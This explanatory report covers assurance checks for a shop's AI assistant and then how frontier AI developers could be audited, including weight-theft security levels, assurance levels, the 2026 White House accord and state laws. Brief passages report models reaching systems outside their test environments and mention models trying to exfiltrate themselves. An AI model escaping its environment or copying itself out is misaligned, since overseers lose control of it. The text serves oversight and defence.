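A programme can keep producing favourable reports long after it stops being able to find problems. Suppose a developer renames the folder where the assistant saves its replies, but the leak scan keeps reading the old one. The scan examines no replies, so it finds no leaks and reports a rate of 0%. The shop would notice this quickly if every report gave the number of items examined and marked the result inconclusive when that number was zero.

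Other broken checks are harder to spot. Someone could plant a known fault in the test copy every month, such as an account with too many permissions, and record whether the checks find it. Even if the checks caught all twelve faults in a year, they might miss up to 22% of such faults (at 95% confidence).

Automated checks also cover only the systems they are connected to. *AI Trust OS* (2026) explains that compliance platforms such as Vanta and Drata retrieve settings from connected services on a schedule and compare them with predefined controls. If the marketing team connected its own AI tool to the customer database through a service that the platform doesn't monitor, the dashboard could still show no problems. Once a quarter, the shop could check its invoices and active access keys for AI tools missing from its inventory, and count them.

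Collected evidence is of little use if nobody reads it. The shop can measure the time between an alert and the first action a person takes, and check which decisions each report has changed. If a monthly report has changed nothing in a year, the shop should probably shorten it or stop producing it, so that staff have time for the alerts that matter.

Exceptions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. The finance director's exception for small refunds expires after six months, but the assistant will keep paying those refunds unless something stops it. The safest solution is to put the expiry date in the refund tool's code, so that automatic refunds end on that day unless someone renews the exception. The shop should also track how many exceptions are overdue and how often it has renewed each exception. If the director has signed the same exception four times, the shop has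 in effect changed its requirement and should say so.

The hardest failure to notice is a set of tests that no longer resembles real attacks. The shop's own tests missed the archive leak. To check for this problem, the shop can track the share of confirmed weaknesses that its own tests found first. If customers and outside testers were first to find seven of the year's nine weaknesses, the tests are probably out of date, though the outsiders may just have been very good. The shop can also compare the success rate of attacks written in the past month with that of its older collection.

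None of these measures should determine anyone's bonus, because a manager who is paid more when there are fewer nonconformities has a reason to leave some unrecorded.

### Is the programme worth its cost?

Companies rarely publish what such a programme costs or how many attacks it prevents, so the shop has to make its own estimates. Intercom's announcement about Fin, for example, includes neither figure.

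Suppose the first year takes 30 days of work to set up the checks, four days a month to run them, 20 days with outside testers and 10 days for the internal audit. That adds up to 108 days. If half of this work is needed only because the assistant can pay refunds by itself, that ability adds 54 days of work for the shop.

The assistant pays about 11,600 small refunds a year. At two minutes per refund, employees would need about 48 days to approve them all. In the first year, automatic refunds would therefore create slightly more work for the shop than they save. They should save more in later years, when the set-up is done, and would compare much better in a shop with ten times as many refunds. A small shop may do better to let the assistant propose refunds and leave the payments to staff, as long as staff have time to read what they approve.

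## Auditing the companies that develop frontier models

The shop has to trust its host on many points, such as who can copy the model's weights and whether the model answering tickets is the one in the test reports. If the host trains one of the world's most capable models, governments and the public also have a stake in the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders with access to non-public information audit the companies that build "frontier" systems, which it defines as general-purpose AI systems no more than a year behind the best.

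### Why a developer is harder to audit than its product

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service that can spend years on the theft. The loss is also permanent, because the developer can't take back stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password.

RAND's (2024) study of how to protect model weights lists 38 ways attackers might try to steal them, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A well-guarded data centre is little help if a researcher keeps a second copy on an ordinary server, so an auditor has to find every copy before judging how secure the weights are.

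Developers also use their models internally, sometimes in versions that customers never see. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal version with wider permissions and no filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an "abstraction error", meaning a wrong conclusion about the whole company drawn from one part of it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed in 2026 that models had reached systems outside their test environments. An audit of released products alone could have missed these environments, so audits should also cover unreleased models, the networks where the company tests them, and any route from those networks to the internet.

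The shop's auditors could open a customer account and attack the assistant from outside, but auditors of a frontier developer need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the log of who opened a file of weights. A company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

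### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs |
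| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
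| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; eight independent layers |

RAND doesn't guarantee that a system at a given security level is safe from its attackers. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart all or most of them. For SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. SL2 also excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

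These levels are difficult to audit against. RAND lists measures for each one but describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure listed for SL3 and still be vulnerable to a criminal group because of one forgotten copy of its model weights. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same company meets SL4.

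A company's security level can also fall without any change at the company. CISA's warning about attackers who use AI agents suggests that criminal groups can now do more than in 2024, when RAND wrote its lists. A defence that would have stopped them then may be too weak today. An auditor who confirms a level should therefore state the date and the assumed abilities of the attacker.

The five levels cover only the theft of weights. A rival could also gain a lot from a developer's research ideas, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five matching levels for protecting these ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them.

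### Preparing for the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It published its first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to 1 billion dollars.

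One design puts model development on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves" on that network, where only approved and signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection is limited to one megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. Compressing them to a quarter of their size first would cut that to about six days. The same connection could carry around 170,000 words of text per second, so researchers could still use the model.

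An auditor can measure this limit without predicting how an attacker would get in, just as the shop's auditors could verify the daily refund cap. But the limit mainly delays theft. A patient thief could copy slowly over months and hide the transfer in normal traffic, so the auditor should also check whether anyone would notice.

The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which many assessors already know. But it has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its buildings, so the company itself judges whether they are protected against the world's strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data. They have yet to add measures specifically for a model that tries to exfiltrate itself, though they expect many of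 the defences against states to help here too.

A developer probably can't reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies have too little reason to pay for it, because each extra layer of security costs more while much of the benefit goes to society, and that some of the necessary powers and capabilities belong only to governments. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme in the United States. If this view is right, a company that an auditor finds short of SL5 may be unable to close the gap by itself.

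### What developers say about their own security

In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that the security levels developers actually meet aren't public and gives only a personal estimate of them. Developers mostly describe their security in their own terms.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect and described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's policy at the time covered criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. This is close to RAND's SL3 but falls short on insiders.

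OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists regular checks by outside auditors among the security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each capability threshold. These levels are targets, and recommending them doesn't show that the company has reached them.

No outsider appears to have published a finding that any developer's weights would withstand the attackers the developer names. Developers hold credentials such as ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, but these cover only the services and controls within their stated scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company may protect its public interface well but leave its training servers or stored weights exposed. It also reports that thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least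 two frontier companies, and says more undisclosed cases are likely.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (corresponding author Miles Brundage) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
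| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Auditors run their own tests, make limited attacks and interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of important systems; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Auditors repeat some of the company's tests, attack more thoroughly and check that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
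| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Auditors monitor continuously, account for computing use and review major decisions as they happen | Tampered monitoring; compromised hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, all sites and full organisational access for several independently chosen teams | Auditors inspect without warning, take sample hardware apart and offer rewards to whistleblowers | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

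At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without verifying them. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. They still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Auditors start to test that assumption at AAL-3, and AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when the company has ample resources and a strong motive to cheat.

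*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so companies can start now. It recommends AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers, such as those that have had a system within three months of the best during the past year. It argues that the extra cost of greater confidence is easier to justify where an audit error could do more harm. It considered AAL-2 feasible from early to mid-2026, given some investment. The two higher levels still need research, and the paper's most optimistic dates for them were early and late 2027.

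Accounting for computing use shows why the higher levels are so demanding. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips and can explain 97% of their use over the past 90 days. The unexplained 3% amounts to 270,000 days of work by one chip. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, that is enough for about 9 × 10^24 operations. This is close to 10^25, the amount of training computation at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An auditor who wants to rule out a secret model of that size therefore needs almost complete records and a way to tell whether they are genuine.

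### A security level is different from an assurance level

RAND's levels describe how strong a company's defences are, while the AALs describe how much an auditor knows about the company. A company with weak security can still be audited at a high assurance level, since a thorough audit can establish with little doubt that its defences are poor.

Suppose one developer claims SL4, and its auditors spend three weeks reading its policies and testing one system at AAL-1. Another claims only SL2, and auditors with full access confirm this at AAL-3. The first may well be more secure, but customers have little evidence beyond its own claim. They know much more about the second, including that it isn't prepared to stop criminal groups or insiders. A useful statement would give levels on both scales, for example "SL3 for the weights of this model, confirmed at AAL-2 in November 2026".

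A claim to a high security level needs a high level of assurance, because a capable attacker needs only one weakness. If a developer keeps its weights in 40 places and protects one of them badly, an auditor who inspects ten at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Inspecting 20 lowers that chance to 50%. If the company leaves the poorly protected copy off its list, the auditor won't find it even by inspecting every listed location, and needs another source of information, such as network records or an employee who is free to talk.

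### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

The largest developers can afford the fees. RAND cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, so an AAL-2 audit at 1 million would have cost about 1% of the first and 0.5% of the second. The larger costs are probably engineers' time and delayed releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that automation will make audits cheaper but says that higher stakes may require more work and cancel the savings. If only the careful companies agree to an audit, they alone bear the costs, which is unfair and a good argument for getting all the leading developers to take part.

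A more serious objection is that an auditor with access to the weights is one more person a spy could bribe. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with such access to a few dozen at most. An AAL-3 audit involves full access to models and many subcontractors, so a company could weaken its security by undergoing one.

Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, and by giving each team access to only one part of the system. They can also do much of the work without holding the weights, for example by using access records to check who has permission to copy them. Technical tools could let an auditor run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that weren't in production. For now, the most sensitive parts of an audit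 probably need a small team working on site.

A shortage of auditors could be harder to fix. If, for illustration, ten specialists needed six months to audit one developer at AAL-2, auditing six developers once a year would take 30 full-time people, which seems feasible. AAL-3 might require a permanent team at each company, and teams of 25 would take 150 people. They would need to understand both language models and the methods of intelligence services, and the developers want to hire them too. A lead auditor can bring in specialists from several organisations, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against expanding so quickly that quality suffers.

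Auditors' independence is harder to protect here than in ordinary certification because there are so few clients. An audit firm that offends one of six developers could lose a sixth of its market. At AAL-2, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to have other sources of income and to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

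Some of its listed contributors work for organisations that assess models or sell assurance, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they could benefit if such audits became normal. This is a reason to look critically at how much auditing they recommend. But the proposal to stop auditees from paying their auditors would limit one of the audit industry's easiest ways to earn money, which counts in the proposal's favour.

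### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino, the two-page accord describes four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

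- The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, but its text leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

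It also contained no dates. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. The task force met the companies on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
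| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force, and try to have the independent board committee meet and check compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit took until 2028. The board committees may also have little to read at their first meetings, because an auditor hired at the deadline would have 31 days, enough for a short AAL-1 audit at best.

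It is also unclear what standard the auditors will apply. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the companies' minimum standards only as internal. Companies must hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. The six companies' auditors might therefore each use a different set of rules, and some companies could write theirs after hiring an auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but none of the December deadlines is for finishing them.

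The published commitments also don't specify how independent an auditor must be, what access the auditor gets, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The controls Mascellino describes mostly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. These controls address the incidents of 2026, but an auditor could check all of them without checking who can copy the weights.

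The accord still improves on a voluntary audit by one company because six competitors have accepted the same kinds of check at the same time. Much of the accord's value will depend on the contracts they sign this month. A good contract would name the standard, the scope, the assurance level and a date for the report, and would let the auditor report directly to the board committee.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

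EU law requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. These duties are separate from the rules for high-risk systems. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, with agreed amendments that bring it close to SB 53. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

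| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of models with systemic risk that sign the code | For its main duties, developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers |
| Security | State which attackers the protection should stop, including insiders, and take measures that achieve this | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a framework that covers security |
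| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators test models, with some exceptions | Describe how the company uses outside assessors; no compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Reporting of incidents | Within five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |

The EU code is the most demanding of the three on security, because a company has to specify which attackers it is defending against, and an assessor can then ask whether its measures would stop them. But its rule on independent evaluators mostly concerns what a model can do, so a provider could have outsiders test whether its model helps with cyberattacks without letting them examine how it stores the model's weights. The code lists independent security reviews among its measures, but a provider can choose other measures that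 achieve the same goal. A provider can also do without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones and found none, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

California's law lets each company choose its own level of security. A developer that publishes modest security practices and follows them complies, much as a company can get a favourable SOC 2 report on controls it chose. Exaggerating is risky, though, because the law bans false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework and allows penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which few product audits cover. But theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the authorities might never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign state, the case that RAND's highest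 levels are meant to prevent.

The published frameworks could partly make up for what the White House accord leaves out. If a company has published security practices under SB 53, its new auditor has a written standard to start from, and readers can compare the auditor's findings with what the company promised. Because a company can fully comply with a weak framework, the auditor would still have to judge whether those practices are strong enough against the attackers the company faces.
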